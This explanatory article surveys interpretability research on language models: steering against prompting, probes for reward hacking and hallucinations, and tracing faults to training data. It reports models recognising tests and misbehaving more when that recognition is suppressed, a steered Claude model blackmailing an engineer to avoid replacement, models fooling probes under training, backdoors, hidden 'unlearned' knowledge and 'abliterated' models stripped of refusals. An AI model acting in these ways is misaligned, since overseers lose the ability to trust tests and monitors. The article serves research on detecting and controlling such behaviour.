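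One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before applying the SAE. When Qwen2.5-7B gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned arithmetic and digits. The strongest feature of the turn-averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge model rated the averaged features as the more complete description in 77 per cent of comparisons. But they were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74 per cent accuracy against 95 per cent for the ordinary features, because averaging loses detail.

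Developers also use ordinary probes for problems they can define. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat to earn a reward, and that probes can detect it in real time. But a probe trained on known kinds of cheating may miss a new kind.

According to Lindsey's December 2026 statement, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A false description wastes some time if a person investigates every alarm, but if an automatic system relies on it to let an agent continue, nobody may notice the mistake until the agent has acted.

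## Whether understanding a model makes it easier to control

A developer who catches a model cheating can block that one answer, but stopping the behaviour means changing the model. The evidence is mixed on whether finding the circuit behind a behaviour helps researchers change it. They can change some behaviours without knowing what produces them, and some parts of a model clearly respond to a concept, but suppressing them changes nothing.

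### Adding a direction

Most of the evidence comes from steering, which uses this formula:

h′ = h + αw

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, w is a direction, and α sets how far to move h along w. The model then continues with h′ in place of h.

The simplest way to find w is to take a difference in means. Suppose a model's activations average (4, 5) on polite texts and (1, 1) on rude ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives w = (0.6, 0.8). If a token's activations are (2, 1) and α is 5, steering changes them to (5, 5), which should make the model more polite. If α is −5, they become (−1, −3), which should make it ruder.

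Representation engineering, the top-down approach of Zou and colleagues, can steer a model with the same formula but finds w by linear artificial tomography (LAT). A researcher pairs up examples, subtracts one example's activations from the other's in each pair, scales each difference to length one, and looks for the direction along which the differences vary most.

### Steering against prompting

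If the aim is only to control a model, steering should be judged against asking the model to behave differently or finetuning it (training it further on examples). *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. Each model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer.

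Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The researchers combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them made the total zero. For each concept, they chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half the instructions and scored it on the other half.

They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. On this test, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

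| Method | Detection | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

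Prompting did much better than the steering methods, especially on the larger model. Its average score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while difference in means stayed at 0.24. Increasing the steering strength didn't close the gap, because with every method it made the model worse at following instructions.

LAT's poor results are weak evidence against representation engineering as a whole. The task was to mention a concept, whereas Zou and colleagues were more interested in qualities such as honesty. Wu and colleagues also applied LAT to ordinary example texts, without prompts asking the model to consider the concept.

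The probe is one of the best detectors in the table and the worst at steering. To see how this can happen, suppose a concept raises one number in the residual stream, and noise moves that number and a second one up and down together. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise. Steering along the detector's direction would raise the first number and lower the second, although the concept doesn't affect the second. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect a concept didn't improve steering either.

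Wu and colleagues accept that SAEs did poorly partly because an automatic system had given their features bad labels, which tended to describe single words. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by labelling features differently. They took posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users had already tagged with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active on posts with one tag but on few other posts. They dropped features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a strength for each. These features steered almost as well as LoRA, though still not as well as prompting. Some SAE features can therefore steer well once people have found the right ones, but an SAE may not have a good feature for whatever a developer wants to control.

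Two other papers leave the ranking mostly unchanged. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) cites several comparisons in which SAEs didn't consistently beat difference in means. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) notes that a prompt also works by changing activations, and trains a steering method to imitate those changes. The best versions compared well with strong steering methods, but the paper says steering in general still struggles to outperform prompting.

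Jørgensen and Hansen point out that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair to steering, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That training is a reason to use prompting when an instruction is enough, and steering is more interesting for the cases where it isn't.

### Making a test look real

Telling a model that it isn't being tested is unlikely to stop it from recognising a test, and may even make it more likely to do so. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda recounts in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the model appeared to be 0 per cent misaligned on Anthropic's tests, but was also much better than earlier models at recognising them, so the score was hard to trust.

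Anthropic's researchers recorded a model's activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted the difference between the two while the model ran. According to Nanda, the model then no longer seemed to treat the tests as tests, so the researchers could again measure how it behaved. *Neurons for Desperation* reports a talk in which Lindsey said that a Claude model misbehaved more when the team switched off its recognition of tests.

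This impressed Google DeepMind's team for two reasons. Nobody could have done the experiment a year earlier, because models weren't good enough at recognising tests. And the method that worked was one of the simplest forms of steering. Nanda says the goal of near-complete understanding contributed nothing to it.

The experiment is a good example of control without much understanding. The two kinds of prompt may differ in more than whether they describe a test, so the direction may also represent other differences, such as how formal the situation is. If a model misbehaves more after steering, its developers have to show that it is behaving as it would in real use and that the steering hasn't damaged it. Comparing the result with steering of the same strength in random directions would help to rule out damage.

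### What a successful push proves

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cautions more generally against assuming, as many researchers do, that a direction stands for one concept, that a larger multiple of the direction means more of that concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. Under these assumptions, doubling a push towards gloom should produce a gloomier answer.

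Hewitt trained a single direction that steers a model towards one of four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending on which of four strengths is used. Hewitt also trained two directions that each steer the model well towards their own task but steer it towards an unrelated third task when added together.

Hewitt's experiments show that a direction's effect at one strength isn't enough to establish what it means, or what it will do at another strength. They don't show how common strange directions like Hewitt's are among the ones people normally use. A critic could object that Hewitt went looking for them, and that averages of real activations or SAE features would be more predictable. Hewitt sees no reason to call those more natural, and invites anyone who does to define "natural" and show that the definition excludes these examples. A developer who plans to steer a deployed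 model in several ways at once would have to test the combination, since tests of each direction alone could miss their combined effect.

Sometimes understanding a model's behaviour is enough to control it, even without understanding the mechanism. In a widely shared experiment, GPT-6 Astra improved the maths of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by writing a program that edited its weights without any training. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) showed that the edit amounts to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activations. Many readers had taken the experiment to mean that Astra could reason directly about weights. The prompt had mentioned that the small model might be getting stuck in loops. Astra read some of its answers, confirmed this, wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, and used them to find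 the direction. None of these steps required knowing what circuit causes the looping.

### From a mechanism to an intervention

Anthropic's November 2025 study of "harm pressure" started with a mechanism and used it to change a model's behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answered all 129 easy two-choice questions correctly, but under harm pressure, when the user announced a harmful purpose, it got only 62 right (48.1 per cent).

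With the harmful context, a feature for correct answers was still more active on the right answer in about 93 per cent of cases, so the context didn't seem to have changed which answer the model represented as correct. But the attention heads that normally select the answer now gave both options similar amounts of attention, which doesn't fit the explanation that they still picked out the right answer and a later layer swapped it for the wrong one.

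The remaining explanation was interference in how those heads match queries to keys. Normally, a query feature for needing an answer combines with a key feature for correct answers to raise the right option's score. When the user announced a harmful purpose, a refusal feature in the query also combined with harm-detection features in the keys, which lowered the score. The effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature hardly interacted with the correct-answer feature, so it was reacting to signs of harm rather than to correctness.

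The score of 48.1 per cent fits this account, because a model whose attention had been disrupted would score about 50 per cent when choosing between two options. A model that always gave the wrong answer would score zero.

When the researchers suppressed the refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93 per cent. They got the same result by suppressing it only in the queries of some attention heads in the middle layers. This is strong evidence about the mechanism, because the narrower intervention worked where it should if the explanation is correct.

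The researchers identified the keys' part in the mechanism too, but couldn't control it reliably. If harm detection on the right answer lowers that answer's score, suppressing the detection should help, but this didn't consistently restore the right answers. Making the wrong answer look more harmful did, bringing accuracy to 81 per cent, though the researchers had to intervene in more layers and earlier ones. They suggest that harm detection may be spread over many layers and several features. They also found that the part of the activations their features don't capture interacts with the refusal feature in ways they haven't worked out.

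The study doesn't report any test of side effects, and there are reasons to expect some. The refusal feature is active in many conversations where the model detects harm and offers an alternative. The researchers found signs of similar interactions when the model sends users who list medical symptoms to a doctor, and when it responds to a request for a fake invoice with a template for a real one. Suppressing the feature everywhere might weaken these responses too. Restricting the change to a few attention heads should disturb less, but that also needs testing. Higher accuracy in this experiment also means giving more help to people who have said they will do harm, so most developers wouldn't want to release the change, even though it is a good test of an explanation.

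Multiple-choice scores are also a poor way to look for damage from steering, because a model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) found that these scores can miss the harm steering does to a model's written answers.

### Features that respond but don't steer

Explanations of a feature usually begin with what it responds to. In May 2026, Anthropic showed that this can be a bad guide to what the feature controls. Researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that looked almost the same. Both were active on the word "green", sat in the middle layers, and directly raised the scores of words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

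A feature affects the answer mostly through the later features that take it as input. The researchers listed the later features that each one connects to, giving more weight to pairs that are often active together. The feature that had no effect connected mainly to features for the six-character hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours. The other connected to features for naming colours, including one that promotes saying "green". This suggested that the first feature should matter when the question is about codes. Asked for the hex value of green, the model normally answers 00FF00. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model answered 0000FF, the code for blue.

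To test this more widely, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, and scored it 0 if it put the right one first and 1 if it put it last, so guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.446 with the usual information about each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw the later features. In a group of five, that would move the right feature from an average position of about 2.8 to about 2.4. The connections helped, but ten groups is a small test, and the improved score is still closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking.

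The same method identified the important feature in a safety test. Claude Haiku 4.5 had several features related to desperation, but only one connected to features that suggested acting on it. The others connected to features for discussing it. In a scenario where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, Haiku normally recognises the test and refuses. Strengthening the feature linked to action made it blackmail the engineer, while strengthening the others had no effect. A monitor that watched all of these features equally would raise many alarms over conversations that only mention despair. Like other steering results, this doesn't show that desperation causes blackmail when no one has altered the model's features.

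Harabor and colleagues found a similar gap with backdoors. Anthropic had reported that simple probes could detect models with backdoors. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion weights, using a direction built from the six questions in that report, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction based on the backdoor's trigger did better, but a user who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger. No single intervention removed the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them.

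Steering research is already in wide use, though not mainly for safety. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction associated with refusing, so the model agrees to almost anything. People can do this without knowing how the model decides what to refuse. Since most of these models come from individuals and all of them differ from the originals, an added backdoor would be hard to notice.

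### Neurons as ready-made steering vectors

The inputs that activate a feature don't always match its effects on the model's output, so it makes sense to consider both when choosing parts of a model. Shone and Dunlap did this with ordinary neurons, which may be easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so it is in effect a steering vector that the model applies on its own in certain contexts. A researcher can apply that vector in other contexts too.

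Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions, and J-lens readings of what the neuron adds. In their tests on open-weight models, the neurons' vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. Trained classifiers usually detect harmful text better than neurons do, but the neurons are already in the model. A developer who has no labelled examples of a new problem could start with neurons and train something better later.

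They may be more useful for auditing. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning, using models whose training had given them a known hidden behaviour. Some had backdoors, and some showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. Others had picked up a trait through subliminal learning, from another model's output that seemed unrelated to it. The comparison identified neurons behind the trained behaviours, and Shone and Dunlap used it to build methods that help an auditor find such behaviours from the weights.

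An auditor who has only the finished model can't make this comparison, and it wouldn't reveal a behaviour that existed before finetuning. But unlike steering scores, it can show whether a model has changed internally as much as its outputs suggest. Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and found that most appeared only to hide it.

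## How interpretability could make outputs more reliable

A reliable model rarely produces wrong or unwanted outputs, even on inputs unlike those in its tests. A model whose hazardous knowledge is only suppressed, not removed, may pass its developer's tests and still output that knowledge when a user asks in an unusual way.

Reliability is different from repeatability, which means giving the same output every time. When Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers about Richard Feynman from a model, a false date in one would have been in all of them. A model can also vary its wording and still be right every time.

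Asking a model several times and taking the majority answer removes only some errors. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 70 per cent of the time, the majority of five tries is right about 84 per cent of the time. If the model picks the right one only 30 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 16 per cent of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. The votes alone don't show which case applies. The model's activations might, if they differ between recalled facts and fabricated ones.

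### When a model mistakes a familiar name for knowledge

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Lindsey and colleagues traced one cause of hallucinations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks Haiku a question, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress these default features. Haiku therefore answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

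This goes wrong when Haiku has learned to recognise a name but hasn't learned the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper by other people, because his name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal.

The team tested the explanation by activating the known-entity features on the question about Michael Batkin, and Haiku produced a false answer. This supports the proposed mechanism, but a few traced prompts can't establish what share of hallucinations it causes. There is also no obvious fix, because making the default refusal harder to suppress would prevent some guesses but also make Haiku decline more questions it could have answered correctly. A better signal would track whether the model has learned the particular fact.

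### Catching invented facts as the model writes them

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find such a signal. They asked models for long answers full of specific details, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each name, date or citation as supported or not. A probe near the end of the model learned to predict these labels from each token's activations. The probe's score for a name or date is the highest score among its tokens, because the error may be in only one token, such as the last digits of "born in 2002".

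The main alternative to probes is semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely the meanings vary. It requires much more computation than a probe, and it has difficulty detecting mistakes that a model makes every time.

The team scored each method by how often it ranked an invented detail above a supported one, so guessing scores 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, semantic entropy scored 0.71 and a linear probe 0.87. A version of the probe that also involved finetuning the model slightly to make detection easier scored 0.90. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the supported details, this version caught 72 per cent of the invented ones, compared with 39 per cent for semantic entropy. The probe did about as well on medical questions, which weren't in its training data. It also detected wrong answers to maths problems, with a score of 0.875.

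These figures depend on imperfect labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, their labelling system found 81 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unaltered details. Because the probes are meant to detect invented details, they can also miss a false connection between real ones, such as a claim that Marie Curie discovered penicillin.

Obeso and colleagues tried stopping the model and having it say "I don't know" whenever the probe's score rose above a threshold. On a set of hard factual questions, the model without a probe attempted about 80 per cent and got fewer than 30 per cent of those right. Stopping raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered, but cutting hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of its correct answers. The researchers consider the probes too unreliable for production use.

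Probes trained on one model's activations also worked when that model read text by other models, usually scoring only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. *Grounding Probes* (2026) likewise detected hallucinations from the activations of a separate "observer" model, with a score of 0.89. This method can therefore be used to check a model whose weights are private. It also suggests that the probes may partly detect features of the text that any well-informed reader would notice, so their success doesn't show that the model that wrote the text represented it internally as made up.

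### When probes stop working

Some hallucination detectors have done much worse on new tests. *PARALLAX* (2026) re-ran several published activation-based methods and found that five scored close to chance on every dataset. Two others still did well, each averaging about 0.88 across twelve models on one benchmark. In the same study, the probabilities that models gave their own tokens were almost useless for detecting hallucinations, scoring 0.54 and 0.51 on two datasets, because the models were just as confident in wrong tokens as in right ones. So activations can contain information that output probabilities lack, but a detection method may still fail to find it.

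A probe can fail just because the text was produced in a different way. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a simple direction scored 0.943 on carefully paired examples but only 0.477 on text the model had generated itself, which is no better than guessing. The direction that separated true from false in the generated text was almost at right angles to the original one. Because the probes are so simple, developers can refit them with few new examples if they notice that the old probe has stopped working.

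### What a monitor does to the error rate

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. A monitor flags 90 per cent of the wrong answers and 5 per cent of the correct ones. If the developer withholds every flagged answer, that removes 180 wrong answers and 490 correct ones. Of the 9,330 answers that reach users, 20 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

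The benefit shrinks if the monitor catches fewer errors, which might happen when users bring up unfamiliar subjects. The table keeps false alarms at 5 per cent and includes a monitor that flags answers at random.

| Errors caught | Answers held back | Wrong answers that reach users | Error rate among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 670 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 590 | 100 | 1.1% |
| 5% (random) | 500 | 190 | 2.0% |

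When the monitor's catch rate falls from 90 to 50 per cent, five times as many wrong answers reach users, but the number of alarms drops by only 12 per cent. A developer who watched only the alarms might not notice the decline. To detect it, someone has to check a sample of the unflagged answers, most of which will be correct at these rates.

Even the better monitor holds back 490 correct answers to stop 180 wrong ones. That may be acceptable if a person or a slower system can check all the answers held back, but it would annoy users who get no answer.

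The example also treats each answer as a single claim. If a long answer contains 20 correct claims and the probe has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. For long answers, marking or correcting individual claims therefore makes more sense than withholding the whole answer.

### Using a probe as a reward

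Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, taught Gemma 3 12B to correct its own claims. Their system, which they developed at Goodfire, works like this:

1. One probe finds checkable claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. When the second probe raises an alarm, the system asks the model to keep, withdraw or correct the claim.
3. Two more probes score the result, one for withdrawals and one for corrections. During training, they read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model.
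4. Reinforcement learning makes responses with high scores more likely.

In use, the system generates 32 attempts at each withdrawal or correction and inserts the best one into the answer before the model continues. This reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent. The original model's answers averaged about 64 checkable claims. If 20 of those were false, the full system would reduce the number to about 8. Of that reduction of 12, training alone would account for 2 and repairing false claims directly for about 3. About 7 would come from having the corrections in the text, which seems to make the model more careful in what it writes next.

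Much of this improvement doesn't require training. A version of the trained system that didn't insert corrections cut hallucinations by 31 per cent. The original model did about as well when it had the same monitor and its own corrections were inserted in the text.

The monitor is the main bottleneck because it missed about 44 of every 100 false claims. Of the 56 or so it caught, the model corrected about 12, properly withdrew 20 and handled 24 badly.

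Probes are also cheap to use. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimated that having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the same responses with web searches would have cost about $344,000. The probes were also more useful than having Gemma grade its own corrections in words. When there were 256 attempts to choose from, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about which corrections were good that was missing from its written grades.

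Training left the number of claims per answer almost unchanged, so the model didn't get its better score by saying less. Gemini both labelled the examples for the probes and graded the final results, so a mistake Gemini tends to make could affect both. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand. Repeated corrections occasionally turned an answer into nonsense.

### Why a signal can lose its meaning

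A probe's score is useful because it normally correlates with something else, such as whether the model is making up a fact. Training a model to lower the score can break that correlation. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, and the probe measures only the first. True claims produce (0, 0) and invented ones produce (3, 0). Training could lower the score by stopping the model from inventing claims, but it could also change the model so that invented claims produce (0, 3). The score would then be 0 even though the model was still inventing claims as before.

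Training favours whatever change lowers the score most easily, and moving the signal a probe detects may be easier than learning to be accurate. Even if the model does become more accurate, its activations may shift during training and leave the old probe pointing in the wrong direction.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) trained models against a probe for reward hacking, or cheating to get a higher score. When the training algorithm could directly compute how to change the activations to lower the probe's score, the original probe became much worse at detecting cheating, even though the model cheated less. A newly fitted linear probe could detect it again, so the activations still contained the information in a different form. But refitting requires new labelled examples of cheating, which become harder to find as cheating becomes rarer.

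Prasad and colleagues reduced the danger by running their reward probes on the frozen copy. The model in training could change its score only by writing different text, because it couldn't directly alter the activations that the probes read. They also never used the monitoring probes as rewards, so those stayed a partly independent check. The reward probes still worked about equally well on the trained model's own activations. They caution that with longer training, a model might learn to write text that fools the probes.

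### Tracing a fault to its training data

Sometimes the best way to remove an unwanted output is to find the training examples that caused it. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model that had learned an unwanted behaviour during preference training, which trains a model to favour whichever of two answers to the same prompt is labelled as better. Before preference training, the model refused a request to spread false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but complied if the user added "no more than 50 words".

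The researchers subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the compliant answer to get a direction for the change in behaviour. They did the same for the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs, then ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched the first one. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused.

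They then changed the data and repeated the preference training:

- Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8 per cent of the data, cut the harmful behaviour by 63 per cent.
- Swapping the labels on the highest-ranked pairs cut it by 78 per cent, with a small loss in maths performance.
- Twenty language models had written the training answers, and removing the data from the worst four cut it by 84 per cent.

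Scoring the whole dataset with the probe cost about $30, compared with $500 for a language model to judge each pair. The judge did better when the researchers removed few pairs, and the probe did better when they removed more. All these results come from 120 test prompts, each combining a harmful request with a formatting instruction.

This method starts with a behaviour that someone has already noticed, whereas Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, published in June 2026, looks for problems before training. It runs a preference dataset through a model and compares the concepts active on preferred and rejected answers. Its predictions explained about 90 per cent of the variation in how much each behaviour changed with training (an R² of 0.9). It also found a group of examples that taught models to write enthusiastically about characters whose flatulence kills fish, which few developers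 would have thought to test for.

The researchers couldn't fully fix every problem they found. One group of examples taught models to give more links when users asked about sensitive subjects, and almost all of those links were invented. Changing the data or the training only partly reduced both this behavior and a tendency to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), the technical paper behind the method, proposes that developers review such concepts before training and decide which ones a model may learn.

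Goodfire sells a product based on this research, but outsiders can check more of it than usual because Ai2 publishes the training data and intermediate versions of its OLMo models. Most leading developers keep theirs private, so only their own staff can trace a fault this way. At Anthropic, for example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues linked Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected replies in Russian to badly translated training prompts.

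Removing training examples can fix a habit only if a limited set of them is responsible for it. If the habit comes from small influences spread across the whole dataset, or the model had it before this stage of training, there may be nothing useful to remove.

### Why none of this is a guarantee

A guarantee would put a limit on the error rate for every input of a specified kind. The results for probes, rewards and edited data are averages on test sets, and a monitor that catches 90 per cent of errors on average can still miss every error of one rare kind. Compact proofs are meant to provide guarantees, but so far they have not proved anything useful about a whole language model.

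The methods also depend on someone recognising the error. A fact-checker has to label invented dates before a probe can learn to detect them, and a developer has to decide that compliance with a request is a fault before tracing where it came from. People can look up dates and citations, but it is much harder to recognise a subtle mistake in a long piece of research, or advice that suits the model's aims more than the user's. If people leave a kind of error unlabelled, a reward based on their labels won't discourage it.

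### The forecasts of 2025 and the position in December 2026

In April 2025, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His separate bet on an "MRI for AI" has a deadline between 2030 and 2035, so it is too early to judge.

The 2027 goal is in doubt. If "by 2027" means the start of the year, Anthropic has less than a month left, and its production monitors aren't yet that reliable. If it means the end of the year, Anthropic has time to make progress, but some of the work Lindsey describes may not affect safety until as late as June 2028.

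Hendrycks and Hiscott's pessimism is harder to judge, because they named no date and no measure of success. Looking inside models has produced a 58 per cent cut in hallucinations and a 63 per cent cut in a harmful behaviour. But both cuts came from probes and directions, which are close to the representation engineering they recommended. The work tracing the circuit behind Haiku's hallucinations is a better example of the research they criticised. It explains an error well, but it hasn't led to a comparable published reduction in errors.

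The usual alternative is to train models to behave better. In the same December statement, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For instance, a model that has learned to express uncertainty in medical conversations might still present guesses about law as fact. Tests on medical questions would show an improvement, and the developer would discover the remaining problem only by testing legal questions too, or with a monitor that still works on them.
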